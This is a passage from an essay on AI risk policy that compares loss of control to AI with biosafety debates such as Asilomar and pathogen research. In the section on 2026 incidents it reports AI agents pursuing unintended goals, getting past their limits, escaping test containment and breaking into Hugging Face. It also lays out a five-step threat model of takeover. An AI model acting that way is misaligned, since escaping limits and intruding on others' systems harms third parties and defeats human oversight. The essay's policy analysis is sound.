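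The standard for policy cannot require past incidents, because the first incident with mirror bacteria might be the catastrophe. The warning about these bacteria is credible because its mechanism has separate steps, such as evading the immune system and finding food, and biologists can test some of them without building the organism. Someone who fears an alien invasion cannot describe such steps, because nobody has found any aliens or knows how they would get here.

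A credible hazard can still turn out to be harmless, as recombinant DNA did. The test only identifies fears that justify some precaution while people learn more. The right amount of precaution depends on its cost and on how many of the steps evidence supports.

### The AI incidents of 2026

The feared loss of control to AI would take at least five steps. AI agents would pursue something their developers did not intend, get past the limits placed on them, act together on a large scale, keep people from stopping them, and do irreversible harm. OpenAI's agents took the first three steps when they broke into Hugging Face, but not the fourth, because people caught and stopped them.

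Expert concern about AI has grown a lot since Grace compared AI with recombinant DNA in 2015. She judged that AI researchers rarely led efforts on the risk, whereas Asilomar's organisers were among the most eminent biologists. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies have since signed the statement on extinction. Other eminent researchers, such as LeCun, dismiss the danger, but Watson and two other Nobel laureates voted against the Asilomar document too.

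By these criteria, loss of control to AI is a credible hazard, and the evidence for it most resembles the evidence on pathogen research in 2014. In both cases, accidents had shown that containment can fail, but the path from an accident to a catastrophe had to be inferred. The inference is weaker for AI. Flu pandemics have killed millions of people, so only the laboratory origin of a future one was speculative, whereas no machine has ever taken control of a society. The AI incidents therefore support concern about agents that escape and cause serious damage much more directly than they support any estimate of the probability of extinction.

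They also undermine one of Asilomar's solutions. Berg and colleagues let research continue because they could match each experiment to a level of containment, then relax the rules as evidence of safety came in. AI developers can copy this only if their test environments contain the systems being tested. The environment failed in 20 of the 22 incidents in the study, though a list of incidents leaves out tests in which nothing went wrong.

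The policies of 2014 to 2017 would be easier to adapt. A government could require outside review for a small class of training runs or tests, and collect reports of accidents, as NSABB proposed for laboratories. It would also have to judge the value of the restricted work, which is hard even after years of research. The US Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026) found no broad agreement on how far the pathogen experiments had led directly to vaccines.

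AI companies, however, pay for their own research, so the government cannot withhold grants, as it did with virologists. It would need a law that binds private companies, and the sceptics' demand for a public justification fully applies to such a law. Officials could cite the break-in at Hugging Face as part of that justification, but not anyone's p(doom), just as the NIH could not have justified its rules with Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years.
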